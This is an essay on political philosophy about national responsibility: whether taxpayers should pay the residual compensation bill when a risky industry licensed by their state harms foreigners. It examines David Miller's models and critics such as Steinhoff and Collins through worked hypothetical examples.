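# National Responsibility and Whether Citizens Should Pay for Their State's Risky Industries

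## How a compensation bill reaches the citizen

National responsibility is the idea that members of a nation may be liable, at least financially, for what their nation or its government has done. Philosophers developed it mainly for wars and other acts of states. A related problem arises when a private business in one country injures people in another and the state where the business operates owes compensation. The state pays with public money, so the cost falls on taxpayers, most of whom had no part in running the business and some of whom opposed it. Whether this is fair is a question for political philosophy, although international law shapes the question.

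In a hypothetical case, a democracy with 50 million taxpayers licenses a company to run a dangerous plant, and an accident there causes $10 billion of damage abroad. The company sells what it owns and its insurers pay up to the limit of their policies, which together raises $6 billion. The remaining $4 billion is the residual bill, the part of the compensation debt that the company and its insurers cannot or do not pay. The host state, the state from whose territory and under whose laws the company operated, takes on this bill. Split equally, it comes to $80 for each taxpayer.

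The state doesn't have to split the bill equally or levy a special tax. It can borrow, in which case later taxpayers pay. It can also spend less on roads and clinics, in which case the loss falls on the people who used them, whether or not they pay tax. But a state has no independent stock of resources, so the people it governs end up paying, as the Oxford political theorist David Miller (2008) argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* about the cost of cleaning up old pollution. Even a state that used saved oil revenue would be spending money its citizens could otherwise have had.

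### Two questions

The charge of 80 depends on the claims that the host state owes the victims 4 billion and that citizens should pay what their state owes. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and much confusion comes from treating an argument for one as an argument for both.

The claim that the state is responsible needs defending because the company, rather than a ministry, ran the plant. Miller considers the possible defence that a state that allows a factory to emit sulphur dioxide becomes responsible for the pollution, even if it played no direct part in producing it. International law is more cautious, and broadly holds a state responsible for private conduct when it failed to take the necessary steps to prevent the harm. In both cases, the state's responsibility depends on something it did or failed to do.

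Even if the claim against the state succeeds, the claim about citizens is still open. In *Why the Leviathan needs a leash*, an interview about his work, the Cambridge political theorist Sean Fleming explains that a state cannot act on its own, so only individuals can carry out its responsibilities. Some people will therefore have to pay, but this does not settle which people or how much. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins 2016) separates this problem from the general one of how a society should share its benefits and burdens. The distinction is useful because a tax system could divide the cost of schools and roads justly and still leave it unclear why a pensioner in the capital should pay for a poisoned river in another country.

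Whether citizens should pay may also depend on the state. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak argues in an LSE blog post (2021) that most citizens of real democracies share the duty to repair their governments' wrongs. But she thinks citizens of some other states should not have to pay, even when their state owes compensation, regardless of what international legal practice implies.

### The state as one legal person

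The question of whether citizens should pay largely does not arise in international law, because claims are made against the state. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of draft rules with commentary from the United Nations' body of legal experts, treats the state as a single legal person. Domestic law often divides a state into ministries and agencies that a claimant can sue separately, but those divisions do not apply at the international level. In the invented case, a foreign government with a valid claim would press it against the host state as a whole and would have no separate claim against the department that issued the licence or the 50 million taxpayers.

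The host state could not defend itself by producing the licence, either. The International Law Commission explains that a breach of an international obligation is still a breach even if the state's own law allowed or required the conduct.

The state decides how to raise the money. Miller recommends much the same arrangement for the costs of fighting climate change: states take on the costs first, and each then divides its share among its citizens by rules agreed internally. A state might tax the industries that emit most, or give every citizen a carbon budget. His practical reason is that no agency could set and enforce a target for every person on earth. He also wants, on principle, to intrude as little as possible on national self-determination. A host state with a residual bill has a similar choice, and could put a levy on the company's whole industry before drawing on general taxation.

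Calling the state a legal person does not establish that it can act. The International Law Commission grants that every act of a state involves some human being's action or omission. Fleming (2017), in *Moral agents and legal persons*, distinguishes two current answers to why the state should be held responsible instead of those human beings. According to the agential theory, states are moral agents, much as people are. The state is a group agent, meaning an organised body, such as a company, whose decision procedures let it act and answer for its acts as one. According to the functional theory, states are legal persons that act vicariously, through individuals.

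Much then depends on who makes up the state. In *Responsibility for States' Actions*, the philosophers Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith list many candidates, including the citizens taken together, the government, its leader alone, and the executive, legislature and courts along with the public service. If the state is its citizens taken together, a tax of 80 each collects the debt from the body that incurred it. If the state is a narrower set of officials and institutions, an ordinary taxpayer is not part of it, and charging her requires a further reason. Collins and Lawford-Smith think there may be such reasons, including citizens' ability to put things right, their authorisation of the state, the benefits they draw from it and their complicity in what it does.

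### Blame, outcome responsibility and liability

The word "responsible" hides several different charges, and the taxpayer may be open to one of them without being open to the rest.

Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for what one did. A man who lights a bonfire against his neighbour's shed on a windy day and then goes indoors deserves blame if the shed burns down. In *Outcome Responsibility*, Alexa Zellentin (2018) gives the usual conditions: he could and should have known of the danger, he could have acted otherwise, and his action caused the harm.

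Suppose the same man takes every reasonable precaution, but a rare gust catches a dry piece of wood and the sparks burn down the shed anyway. Zellentin, who adapts this example from Miller, observes that nobody would think blame appropriate, yet most people would expect him to apologise and pay. The fire was still his doing, so he bears what Miller, borrowing a term from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, calls outcome responsibility. This means being credited or debited with the results of what one does, whether or not one is to blame. It requires more than having helped to cause the result. A shopper who is shoved into a shelf of glasses isn't outcome responsible for the breakage, because he contributed to it only as a falling object might have.

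Liability is a duty to bear the cost of repairing a harm, with or without blame. For example, the owner of a plumbing firm must pay for a ceiling her employee flooded, even if she trained him well and neither caused the flood nor did anything wrong.

Outcome responsibility is a common ground of liability, but it does not always lead to liability. Zellentin argues that the victim's loss must also be wrongful. Miller describes a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it dangerous. When the damage comes to light, the polluter must clean it up or compensate the victims. Miller allows exceptions, for example where the causal link is very indirect, or where the process that made the waste greatly benefited the wider community. A host state in the invented case would probably claim both exceptions.

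Blame and the duty to pay can also fall on different people. Collins and Lawford-Smith point out that someone may be culpable for a bad outcome but have no obligation to remedy it, because he is unable to, while someone else may have the obligation without being culpable, perhaps because nobody else is able to help. If the company in the invented case was careless, it is to blame for all 10 billion of the damage but still cannot pay the last 4 billion. Most of the taxpayers are to blame for none of it. A taxpayer who protests that she did nothing wrong is very likely right, but she has answered only a charge of blame, not a claim that she is liable. Those who would charge her must justify that claim on separate grounds.

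People often defend liability without fault as a useful convention, because everyone gains from a rule under which whoever causes an accident pays, and everyone can insure against it. Zellentin accepts this for future accidents but thinks it unfair to apply such a rule to people who had no notice of it. So it may matter a good deal whether the host state announced, before it issued the licence, that the treasury would cover whatever the insurers did not. An announcement would have given citizens the chance to object or to demand that the company carry more insurance, a chance they don't get if parliament makes the rule after the accident.

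### Nations, states and taxpayers

A nation is a people with a shared identity and culture, while a state is the set of institutions that governs a territory. The two often overlap, but a state can disappear while its people and factories remain. Miller asks whether the present German state should be responsible for pollution from heavy industry under the German Democratic Republic, the communist state that ceased to exist in 1990. Partly because of such cases, he prefers to trace old debts through nations, whose members inherit benefits from earlier generations and, he argues, the costs that come with them.

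The taxpayers who fund a new compensation debt are not exactly the people who share a national identity, nor exactly those who live under the state's institutions. A foreign nurse who has settled in the host state pays her share of 80, while a citizen who emigrated twenty years ago may pay nothing, although he still thinks of the country as his own. Basing liability on shared national identity would include him and exclude her, and basing it on living under the state's institutions would do roughly the opposite.

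### Lawful danger, and danger without harm

An unjust war is wrong from the start, so the case for compensation has an obvious starting point, but a licensed plant may be legal even on the day it explodes. The International Law Commission's rules cover only conduct that international law forbids. The commentary adds that states sometimes owe compensation for conduct that international law permits, as when a government takes property for a public purpose. The taking is lawful but carries a duty to pay, and the state commits a wrong only if it fails to pay.

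For Zellentin, a victim's loss is wrongful if it results from a wrongful act, or if it results from a permissible act but infringes their rights. The company could have met every condition of its licence and still have poisoned wells that their owners had a right to keep clean.

The residual bill pays for harm already done. A payment for exposure to risk would instead go to people for having had to live with a danger, whether or not the accident ever came. Suppose the plant carried a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the 10 billion of damage. The expected damage would be 0.01 × 10 billion, or 100 million a year, which is 2 per taxpayer. If the host state paid the people at risk that sum every year, including years when nothing happened, and then compensated them in full after an accident, it would have paid them twice for much the same thing. Full compensation would not cover the effects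 of the danger itself, such as worry, spending on shelters, and houses that nobody would buy.

International law has no general rule on whether a state must cause damage to breach an obligation. The International Law Commission says this depends on what the obligation requires. It gives the example of a treaty under which states promise to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact the law is in breach even if no other state can point to a loss. A treaty could similarly forbid exposing foreigners to danger, whether or not they are harmed. Whether the people exposed should then receive money, and how much, is a separate question.

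### Who bears the cost of a mistake

If the arguments for charging citizens are bad, the host state takes 80 from each of many people who do not owe it. Pasternak, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), is troubled that the burden falls even on citizens who protested against the policy, did not know of it, or had no means of political influence. The legal chapter *International Responsibility for Global Environmental Harm* accepts that sanctions on a state burden individuals who are not responsible for its failure, but adds that citizens have a political obligation to improve their states.

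Excusing innocent taxpayers is also a way of allocating the loss, because someone else must then bear it. Suppose that one taxpayer in ten campaigned against the plant and that the state excuses all 5 million of them. Either the other 45 million pay about 89 each, though most of them are no more to blame than the campaigners, or the victims go without 400 million. If the state excuses everyone, the victims bear the whole 4 billion. They are at least as innocent as the taxpayers, and as foreigners they had no vote in the state that licensed the plant. In the ordinary case of the bonfire, Zellentin thinks it fairer for the person who caused the damage to pay than for the victim to. That comparison does not settle who should pay the residual bill, since the taxpayers did not cause the damage themselves.

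On a more practical level, fairness to taxpayers can matter to the victims because it may affect whether they are paid. Miller argues that, because no world authority can enforce a climate agreement, states are unlikely to comply unless they believe their share of the costs is fair, and that governments must also persuade their own people. Compensation is probably similar, since a government that cannot explain to its voters why they owe the 80 may well decide not to pay.

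## David Miller's case for national responsibility

Miller offers an explanation that a government could give to voters who ask why they owe the 80. He set it out in an article, *Holding Nations Responsible* (2004), and at greater length in a book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). Roughly, a nation that keeps the rewards of its own decisions must also pay for the damage they do, and its members share in both. The argument has five steps:

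1. Whoever is outcome responsible for a result should normally keep the gains from it and bear the costs, including the cost of compensating other people.
2. Some groups produce results together, so the group as a whole can be outcome responsible.
3. In such groups the responsibility passes down to the members, including some who took no direct part and some who objected.
4. A nation is a group of this kind.
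5. So the members of a nation can be liable for harm that the nation does to outsiders.

Most of Miller's critics attack the claim that nations are groups of the right kind. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, rejects the argument at an earlier step because he thinks only individuals can be responsible. The paper also quotes the main passages of Miller's book at length.

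### Gains and losses

Miller accepts that making polluters pay discourages pollution, but he thinks a more basic reason for it may be that people are agents who make a difference to their surroundings and should answer for that difference, good or bad. He extends the point to teams. Someone who works hard in a team that produces something useful deserves a share of it. If the team damages an environment that other people also use, she shares responsibility for the damage, and it is fair to make her help pay for it.

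Having to pay doesn't imply fault, as with the careful man's bonfire. Miller's example in the 2007 book is a driver who damages someone else's car while rushing a patient to hospital. The driver may deserve admiration and still owe the cost of the repair.

Miller also distinguishes identifying responsibility from assigning it. Identifying responsibility means finding out who meets the conditions for it. Assigning it means deciding that someone will bear a burden, whether or not they meet those conditions, as when a teacher makes the whole class tidy up after one pupil. An assignment can be justified or unjustified, but not correct or incorrect. Miller is interested in identifying responsibility, so he needs to show that taxpayers share responsibility for the harm, not merely that taxing them is a convenient way to fund the debt.

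Miller's argument about nations' gains matters as much as his argument about harms, because he is also arguing against equalising wealth between countries. In *National responsibility and global justice* (2008), an article with the same title as his book, he accepts large inequalities between nations if they result from each nation's own choices and not from rights violations or exploitation. On his view, a nation that saved and invested may keep what it gained. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, describes the theory as holding nations responsible for both the benefits and the harms of their collective decisions.

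Suppose the plant in the invented case paid the host state 200 million a year in tax for 20 years before the accident, a total of 4 billion, equal to the residual bill. Suppose also that a poorer neighbour asked for a share of the revenue during those years, and the government refused on the grounds that the nation itself had decided to build up the industry. After the accident, the same government can hardly tell the neighbour's injured villagers that the decision was the company's alone.

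This argument appeals to consistency, but someone who thinks that countries should share the proceeds of industry across borders can consistently say that they should share the losses too. The argument also has more force against a government that claimed the gains than against a taxpayer who never noticed any. To apply it to the taxpayer, Miller has to explain how responsibility passes from a group to its members.

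Miller doesn't think outcome responsibility is the only basis for liability. Collins lists other links, taken from Miller, between a person and someone in trouble: having merely caused the trouble, being to blame for it, having benefited from it, being able to help, and belonging to the same community. Akhtar (2009), reviewing *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, explains that citizens of rich nations may owe something to the world's poor because of their nation's past injustices, because it failed to set up fair terms of cooperation, or simply because the poverty exists. So if the argument about nations failed, the victims of the plant might still have a claim on the host state's citizens. It would be a claim to help, though, and would probably be for less than full compensation if the victims were not poor.

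### The rioting mob

Miller calls his first account of shared responsibility the *like-minded group model*, and he introduces it with the example of a mob that rampages through a neighbourhood. Some rioters attack people or property, some shout abuse and threats, and others just run alongside, urging them on and adding to the excitement and fear. Miller holds the whole mob responsible for the effects of the riot and liable for the repairs.

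Holding the mob responsible will not clear up the neighbourhood unless individual rioters have to do something about it. Miller thinks it is fair to charge each of them, because each contributed to an activity that was certain to damage other people, whether or not they intended what happened. Because it may be impossible to work out what each one did, he starts from equal shares. If 200 rioters did 400,000 of damage, each would owe 2,000, including those who only cheered. The rioters may later agree that the people who broke the windows should pay more, but Miller thinks this does not affect the fair division of costs between the rioters and their victims.

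To be like-minded in this sense, people must interact as well as want the same thing, and those who act must do so in the light of the support they get from the others. Miller takes a larger example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote about racism in the American South after the Civil War. On Feinberg's account, white Southerners who took no part in violence against black people generally sympathised with it, because they shared a culture of racial inequality. Miller adds that by taking part in the community they helped to sustain the climate of opinion in which the violence happened, even if they spoke against it.

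That addition is hard to defend. In *Collective responsibility and national responsibility*, Pierik (2008) finds the like-minded group model implausible. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, Pierik agrees that all Southern whites were responsible for keeping black people in subjection, but objects that the model makes those who disapproved of lynching as responsible for the victims' suffering as the lynchers were. Steinhoff also cites a review in which Richard Child warns that responsibility assigned in this way is likely to spiral out of control.

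The mob is a poor match for a dangerous industry in any case. A riot is certain to hurt someone, whereas the plant had a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, or about 18 per cent over 20 years. People who welcomed the plant for its jobs were supporting something that would probably never hurt anyone. If an industry was so popular that inspectors did not dare to close an unsafe plant, however, public enthusiasm would have contributed to the accident in roughly the way a cheering crowd contributes to a broken window. But someone would have to show that this had happened, and it would not implicate the many citizens who had no opinion about the plant.

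### The polluting firm

Miller's other account, the *cooperative practice model*, doesn't require a shared outlook. He imagines an employee-controlled firm whose manufacturing process puts chemicals into a river. Some employees want to switch to a different technology that would cost more, but after discussion the majority prefers the existing process. Miller claims that all the employees are responsible for the damage, and that if the firm has to pay for the clean-up, those who wanted to change the process should pay along with the rest.

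Miller gives two reasons for making the dissenters pay. They receive income and the other benefits of the job from a common practice that treats them fairly, and they had a fair chance to influence the firm's decisions. He does not say that they should generally be blamed or punished.

A numerical example, which is not Miller's, shows the appeal of this. Suppose the firm has 100 employees, who vote 60 to 40 to keep the old process. This saves 500,000 a year, which they share equally as pay, so after four years each has received an extra 20,000. Cleaning the river then costs 2 million, or 20,000 each. If everyone pays, they all have the same money they would have had with the cleaner process. If only the 60 who voted for the old process pay, each owes about 33,300, and the 40 dissenters each keep 20,000 from pollution they opposed.

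These figures favour Miller's argument because the clean-up costs exactly what the firm saved. If it cost 10 million, each employee would owe 100,000, five times what they gained, and nothing in Miller's example limits the charge to a member's gain. The benefit helps to explain why the dissenters are among those who pay, but it doesn't set the amount. A rule that people should hand over whatever they gained from a harm would need a different argument.

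This is the closest of Miller's examples to the problem of risky industries. The firm's pollution of the river is an unintended by-product of ordinary work, it harms outsiders, and it continues because the people in charge chose a cheaper process over a cleaner one. A parliament makes a similar choice when it sets the safety rules for a plant. Strict rules raise the company's costs and may drive it abroad, while loose rules expose the neighbours to more danger. Miller could give voters who opposed the loose rules the same answer he gives the dissenting employees.

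The host state differs from the firm, where the same people take the vote, run the process and earn the money. In the host state, citizens elect a parliament, the parliament makes rules, an agency issues a licence, and a company runs the plant. It is therefore unclear which common practice the taxpayers belong to. Most of them don't belong to the plant, since they neither work there nor own any part of it. They do belong to the political community, which gives them votes and public services, though most of those services would have existed without the plant. A defender of Miller should probably choose the political community, because it is the only one of the two in which ordinary taxpayers have any say. Taxpayers would then share responsibility for the decision to allow the plant on certain terms, but not for the way the company ran it.

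### How members can escape

Miller leaves members few ways to avoid their share of the costs. Doing nothing does not excuse them, because a passive member of a mob still lends it support and a passive employee still receives her share of the benefits. Speaking against the decision is not enough either. People who lose a democratic vote must normally comply with the result, however much they dislike it, and Miller thinks they must likewise bear their share of the costs if the decision turns out badly.

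Miller makes an exception for a decision that is so morally offensive, or so far outside the powers of the body that made it, that civil disobedience or something like it would be justified. The minority then has no duty to comply, and presumably no duty to pay.

Few industrial licences would give citizens who oppose them a good case for refusing to pay. A voter who thinks that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident is too high disagrees with her parliament about how much risk is acceptable, and most people would expect her to campaign against the plant rather than sabotage it. But if parliament had let the company leave out a safety system because the wind would carry any leak across the border, someone who opposed that decision would have a good case for resisting it, and so for refusing to pay.

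Miller probably does not intend the exception for decisions outside a body's powers to excuse everyone who opposed licensing a plant that endangers people abroad. One could argue that it does, because foreigners have no vote in the host state and its parliament may therefore have no authority to accept dangers on their behalf. But the people who use the river have no vote in the firm either, and Miller still holds the dissenting employees responsible.

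The requirement that members have a fair chance to influence decisions limits national responsibility more seriously, because subjects of a dictatorship have no such chance. In his lectures on climate change, Miller acknowledges that the actions of an undemocratic state do not express the popular will, and he asks whether it is reasonable to hold people responsible for policies that neither they nor their predecessors controlled. In his 2008 article, he makes national responsibility depend on political control inside the nation and on outside constraints. A colony whose foreign rulers opened a mine would therefore have a good excuse. A poor country that accepted a hazardous plant because its creditors insisted might have at least a partial one.

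The like-minded group model could still implicate people who supported a dictator. This is awkward because it is often dangerous in a dictatorship not to show support, and an outsider can't easily tell whose support is sincere.

Even in a democracy, a fair chance to influence decisions is a matter of degree. An employee of the firm has one vote in 100, can speak at the meeting and knows what the vote is about, whereas a taxpayer in the host state has one vote in tens of millions, casts it for a party with views on dozens of other subjects, and may not hear of the plant until it explodes. Miller needs to claim that the taxpayer still has enough influence to be liable, and the example of a small firm gives that claim little support.

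### From the firm to the nation

According to Akhtar, Miller thinks the members of a nation share, among other things, a public culture. This is a set of understandings about how to run their collective life, including principles for their politics. Such a culture might provide the common outlook that the like-minded group model needs, and a nation's politics might provide the common practice.

Akhtar doubts whether the individuals in a nation are like-minded enough to answer for each other's actions. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that this doubt grows with the size of the group, because the model captures all the members less well and what they have in common becomes too abstract and vague to have the causal force the model requires. For example, rioters share an urge to break things, which leads fairly directly to the damage. Fifty million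 people may share a language and a belief in economic progress, but it would be hard to show that either caused an explosion.

Ulaş also thinks the comparison between an employee-led business and a nation fails in several ways. One obvious difference is that an employee applies for her job and can resign from it, while most people get their nationality at birth and find it difficult to leave unless another country will take them in. This difference matters to Collins as well. She allows that someone who voluntarily signed up to a group's way of making decisions may have to accept the results, but she does not apply this reasoning to states, because they are not voluntary associations.

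How much this weakens Miller's argument depends on why the example of the firm is persuasive. His reasons are that the employees benefit, are treated fairly and have a chance to influence decisions, all of which can also be true of someone born into a group. But readers may be assuming, without noticing, that the employees chose to work there. If the firm were the only employer in a remote valley and nobody could afford to move away, the dissenters would still have votes and receive the extra pay, but the claim that they owe an equal share of the clean-up would seem weaker. The claim would probably still have some force, because they did get the money.

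A different response is to keep the cooperative practice model but apply it to something other than nations. Pierik considers it a good model of collective responsibility but not particularly helpful for nations. According to Steinhoff, both Pierik and the political theorist Jacob Levy think it applies more to states than to nations.

That seems right, at least for a new compensation debt. A nation as such doesn't hold votes, license plants or collect taxes. The Kurds live in several states and have no common parliament that could have refused a licence. Swiss citizens speak different languages and might disagree about whether they form one nation, but they vote in the same referendums and pay the same federal taxes. Applying the model to states still leaves some hard cases. The foreign nurse from the earlier example uses the host state's services but may have no vote there, so she meets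 only part of Miller's test. The citizen who emigrated may still have a vote but receives few benefits.

Miller's case for holding nations responsible is strongest for debts that outlive the people who incurred them. In the climate lectures, Miller imagines two neighbouring villages that farm as cooperatives. Long ago, members of one village raided the other and stole a valuable machine, which their successors still use. Nobody alive today took part, but the village prolongs the injustice by keeping the machine, so it should return it and probably pay some compensation. Nations similarly persist as their members change, so Miller traces old debts through them. He adds that a citizen enjoys her inherited advantages because she is a member, not by accident, so she can't claim them and disown the costs.

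After a recent accident, the state that issued the licence still exists, so the debtor can be identified without appealing to the nation. The argument from inheritance becomes relevant if the state borrows the 4 billion and repays it over 30 years, because children now in primary school would then pay much of it. They had no chance to influence the licence, so the cooperative practice model does not cover them. Their share would have to be justified by inheritance, on the grounds that they receive the debt along with the roads and schools that the industry helped to pay for.

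Miller says, however, that the example of the stolen machine depends on a clear historic wrong, and that the argument fails without one. It may not be obvious that a lawful plant wronged anybody. A state's refusal to pay the victims would be a clearer wrong, and if it lasted for decades, later citizens might inherit responsibility for it.

Ulaş rejects national responsibility altogether and sees this as a positive step. A critic who wants to keep some form of shared liability can base it on membership in a state instead, since citizens of a state do actually vote and receive benefits. This narrower position still faces an objection about the benefits.

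### Keeping the benefits and refusing the bill

Collins quotes the version of the argument in Miller's 2004 article, where he says that people who benefit from a common practice that treats them fairly should also be prepared to carry their share of the costs. She replies that whether the practice treats members fairly depends partly on whether it is fair to charge them for harm that other members did. Miller therefore can't assume fair treatment in order to show that they must pay.

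Her example is a group of five teenagers who do odd jobs together for pocket money. They decide by consensus, or by majority vote if they can't agree. While they are moving a heavy bookcase, one of them, Tim, is chatting and not watching his feet. He stumbles and loses his grip, and the bookcase slides down the stairs and breaks a passing child's foot. Another member, Dawn, had taken great care not to stumble, but she benefits from the group and has a say in its decisions, so on Miller's reasoning she should still help pay the medical bill.

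Collins thinks that Dawn shouldn't have to pay if the only reason for the group to pay is that someone was careless. The teenagers could charge Tim and carry on working together as before, so members don't have to accept or reject the practice as a whole. If the group can keep the benefits of working together without making Dawn pay for Tim's mistake, her overall gain from membership is no reason to charge her.

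This works well against a general appeal to the advantages of living in a country. After the accident, the host state could put a levy on the company's industry, and its courts and schools would go on much as before. A taxpayer could reasonably say that she values the schools and already pays for them, but that they have nothing to do with the plant.

The objection is weaker against Miller's firm because part of the dissenters' pay comes from the polluting process, whereas Dawn's pocket money doesn't come from Tim's carelessness. The dissenting employees can't separate their extra 20,000 from the pollution, although they could give it back.

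The employees also took part in a vote, whereas nobody voted on how careful Tim should be. If only the winning side had to pay for a bad decision, an employee could vote for the cleaner process while hoping to lose, and then enjoy the extra pay without the risk. With a secret ballot, the firm would not know whom to charge. So majority voting may depend partly on a rule that the losing side shares the costs. If so, the benefits and costs of deciding things together are harder to separate than those of doing odd jobs together.

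The size of the bill may determine whether the host state can separate them. If a levy on the industry raises the whole 4 billion, other taxpayers can keep the benefits of living in the state and owe nothing. But if the levy raises only 1 billion before the remaining companies go bankrupt, the other 3 billion, or 60 per taxpayer, must fall either on people who were no more careless than Dawn or on the victims.

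## The individualist objection

Dawn complains that it was Tim who dropped the bookcase. Many taxpayers would make a similar complaint about the plant. Collins's review of *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* opens with people living abroad who have to answer for their governments. They are tempted to reply that it isn't their fault, because they go to protests, live under repression, or were not yet born. Such replies rest on the principle that people answer only for what they themselves do. Miller admits that his theory conflicts with this principle and expects liberals to be alarmed. Steinhoff thinks they should be, because he considers the principle correct.

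### Blame, contribution and payment

The principle has at least three versions, which differ a good deal in strength:

- **Blame:** nobody is to blame for a harm without some fault of her own.
- **Contribution:** nobody is outcome responsible for a harm to which she did not contribute.
- **Payment:** nobody is liable for a harm unless she was at fault or contributed to it.

The blame version of the objection is hard to deny. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agrees with Feinberg that a person can be liable for things she has not done, but cannot be guilty of them. Miller doesn't generally blame the dissenting employees either.

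Miller could also accept the contribution version, since he thinks the dissenters helped cause the pollution and that a rioter who only runs alongside adds to the fear. The dispute is then about what counts as contributing. Steinhoff objects to Miller's claim that a member who does nothing gives passive support, because one could just as easily call inaction passive resistance. He is right that a label can't settle whether the member contributed. But an employee who votes against the old process and then runs the machines every day is not doing nothing. It is harder to say what a taxpayer contributed to an explosion at a plant she had never heard of.

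Only the payment version directly rules out the charge of 80, and as it stands it is too strong. Under it, the owner of the plumbing firm would not have to pay for the flooded ceiling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* adds the example of parents, whom Anglo-American law sometimes makes liable for what their young children do. An individualist can reply that the owner chose to hire the plumber and profits from his work, and that parents took on the care of their child. The principle would then be that liability requires fault, contribution or a chosen role. Most taxpayers did not choose their role, so the amended principle still exempts them, but it goes beyond the simple idea that people answer only for what they do.

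Some of the principle's appeal comes from cases of punishment. According to the encyclopedia, the US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for a whole crew because several sailors misbehaved, and making whole groups liable for a few members' faults does not suit modern industrial societies. But the Navy cancels leave to make the crew feel the loss, whereas a state pays compensation to repair a loss someone else has suffered. If the victims of the plant had already recovered all their losses from the insurers, there would be no reason to collect the 80.

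### Two twins and one murder

Miller starts from equal shares for the rioters partly because it may be impossible to work out what each did. Steinhoff thinks this puts administrative convenience ahead of morality. He imagines that one of two identical twins has committed a murder and nobody can find out which. He then invents a kind of responsibility that a person has whenever either he or his twin committed the murder. Both twins have it, so by Miller's reasoning both should be open to punishment, which is absurd.

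The innocent twin meets none of the conditions of the like-minded group model. He shared no aim with the murderer, did not encourage him and contributed nothing, while Miller holds that every rioter contributed something. The example therefore refutes only the inference that people are all equally responsible when we don't know what each of them did, not the model itself.

In a milder case, both twins throw stones at a greenhouse and break ten panes, and nobody knows who broke which. Charging each twin for five panes seems fair, because both took part and the owner would otherwise pay. If a film later showed that one twin had broken nine, we would say that the even split had been a reasonable guess, not that each twin had been responsible for five.

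Steinhoff distinguishes being responsible from being justifiably held responsible. In his example, if someone will kill you unless you call a tomato a horse, you are justified in calling it a horse, but it is still a tomato. Similarly, an authority that can't find out how responsible each person is may sometimes be justified in treating people as equally responsible, although this doesn't make them so. Steinhoff thinks that more often, treating people this way merely wrongs innocent bystanders.

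The distinction is close to Miller's own, between identifying responsibility and assigning it. Steinhoff objects that Miller promises to identify who is responsible but gives a reason that could only support an assignment. The objection seems correct about the equal shares. It also applies to the invented case, since the figure of 80 is an equal share and isn't based on what any taxpayer did. It therefore can't be defended as a measure of each taxpayer's responsibility, though someone could defend it, for different reasons, as a fair way to assign a cost.

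Steinhoff also asks why the mob should be the relevant group. It could equally be divided into three groups, the attackers, the shouters and the hangers-on, each of which did different harm. If 20 of the 200 rioters did all 400,000 of property damage, they would owe 20,000 each for it, and the rest would answer only for the fear they caused. The same question arises about the plant, since a region may have lobbied for it and customers in several countries may have bought its products. Someone therefore has to explain why the host state's taxpayers are the right group to charge.

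### The taxi and the Sunday club

Steinhoff offers two more examples against the cooperative practice model. The model's conditions are that participants benefit from the practice, are treated fairly, and have a fair chance to influence it, and that the costs stem from the practice's effects on outsiders.

In one example, a taxi driver doesn't know the way, so his passenger tells him where to turn. Both benefit, and both know that driving puts pedestrians at some risk. The passenger can change the route, and the driver can make her get out if he dislikes where she is directing him. The driver gets distracted and runs over a pedestrian on a crossing. Steinhoff says the passenger obviously owes the pedestrian nothing, and few people would disagree.

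The passenger meets all four conditions as Miller states them, so they are not enough. Miller could repair them fairly easily by requiring that members had a fair say in the particular decision that created the danger. The passenger had a say in where the taxi went but not in how carefully the driver watched the road, and the driver's inattention caused the accident. The employees in Miller's example, by contrast, debated the process that polluted the river. If the passenger had told the driver to save time by cutting through a crowded market, and he had hit someone there, she would plausibly owe part of the damages.

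With this repair, much depends on why the plant exploded. If an operator fell asleep at the controls, the taxpayers are much like the passenger. But if parliament had allowed the company to leave one operator alone at night, they are closer to the passenger who asked for the short cut, although each taxpayer had far less say than she did.

The other example is harder for Miller. Wong belongs to a club that meets on Sundays and votes on how to spend the day. The members usually play some sport and then go to a bar, where about every third time a member named Lee starts a fight and the others try to calm him down. Wong has voted to expel Lee, but the majority always outvotes him. Steinhoff concludes that Lee alone is liable for the resulting injuries.

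Wong benefits from the club, which treats him fairly and gives him a vote. The repaired condition doesn't excuse him either, because the members voted on whether to keep Lee and knew what he was like. If they went out on 48 Sundays a year, they could expect about 16 fights. Miller's best defence is probably that the fights are not an effect of the practice. The club exists for sport and company, and Lee fights against the wishes of the others, whereas Miller's firm cannot run its process without polluting the river. That difference is real, but the members keep taking Lee to a bar knowing that he gets into fights. The example therefore shows that Miller needs to explain when one member's wrongdoing counts as part of the practice, though it doesn't refute the model for firms that pollute.

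Steinhoff doesn't say whether Lee can pay. Suppose Lee has no money and a barman needs 3,000 of dental work. Many people would think that the club should pay from its funds, which include Wong's monthly fees, rather than leave the barman with the bill. Wong still wouldn't be responsible for the fight, but the case suggests that "Lee alone" is a more convincing answer to who should pay first than to who should pay when Lee can't. The residual bill raises the second question, because the company that ran the plant can't pay it.

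### Rights, votes and costs

Steinhoff has a general explanation of why the passenger and Wong owe nothing. He thinks someone who harms another person by a justified act owes compensation only if the act infringed that person's rights. His example is Bob, who joins a civil rights protest in the American South although he can foresee that it may provoke the Ku Klux Klan. Klansmen murder one of the protesters. Bob benefits from the movement and has a say in it, but he owes no damages. The victim had a right not to be murdered, but no right that other people stay silent to keep him safe. Steinhoff leaves open whether foreseeable harm might be enough to require compensation when the act is unjustified.

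On this account, a taxpayer who goes to work, buys her groceries and obeys the law does not infringe the rights of anyone abroad, even if these activities help sustain the host state. The minister who signed the licence might, and so might some voters, because Steinhoff says that voting for a crime makes a person liable, while voting against it does not.

This may not make anyone liable for the plant, since licensing a plant that will probably never hurt anyone is not obviously a crime. Suppose the state charged only the 26 million people who had voted for parties that supported the plant. Each would owe about 154, but many of them would have chosen the party for its policy on schools, and these voters did no more to bring about the accident than many who voted the other way.

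Steinhoff also rejects Miller's claim that people who lose a democratic vote must comply with the result and share its costs. He says that a pedestrian at a red light on an empty street may cross even if a majority has voted to forbid it. This example is not very persuasive about sharing costs, because crossing an empty street leaves nobody worse off, whereas a taxpayer who withholds her 80 leaves a gap that other taxpayers or the victims must fill.

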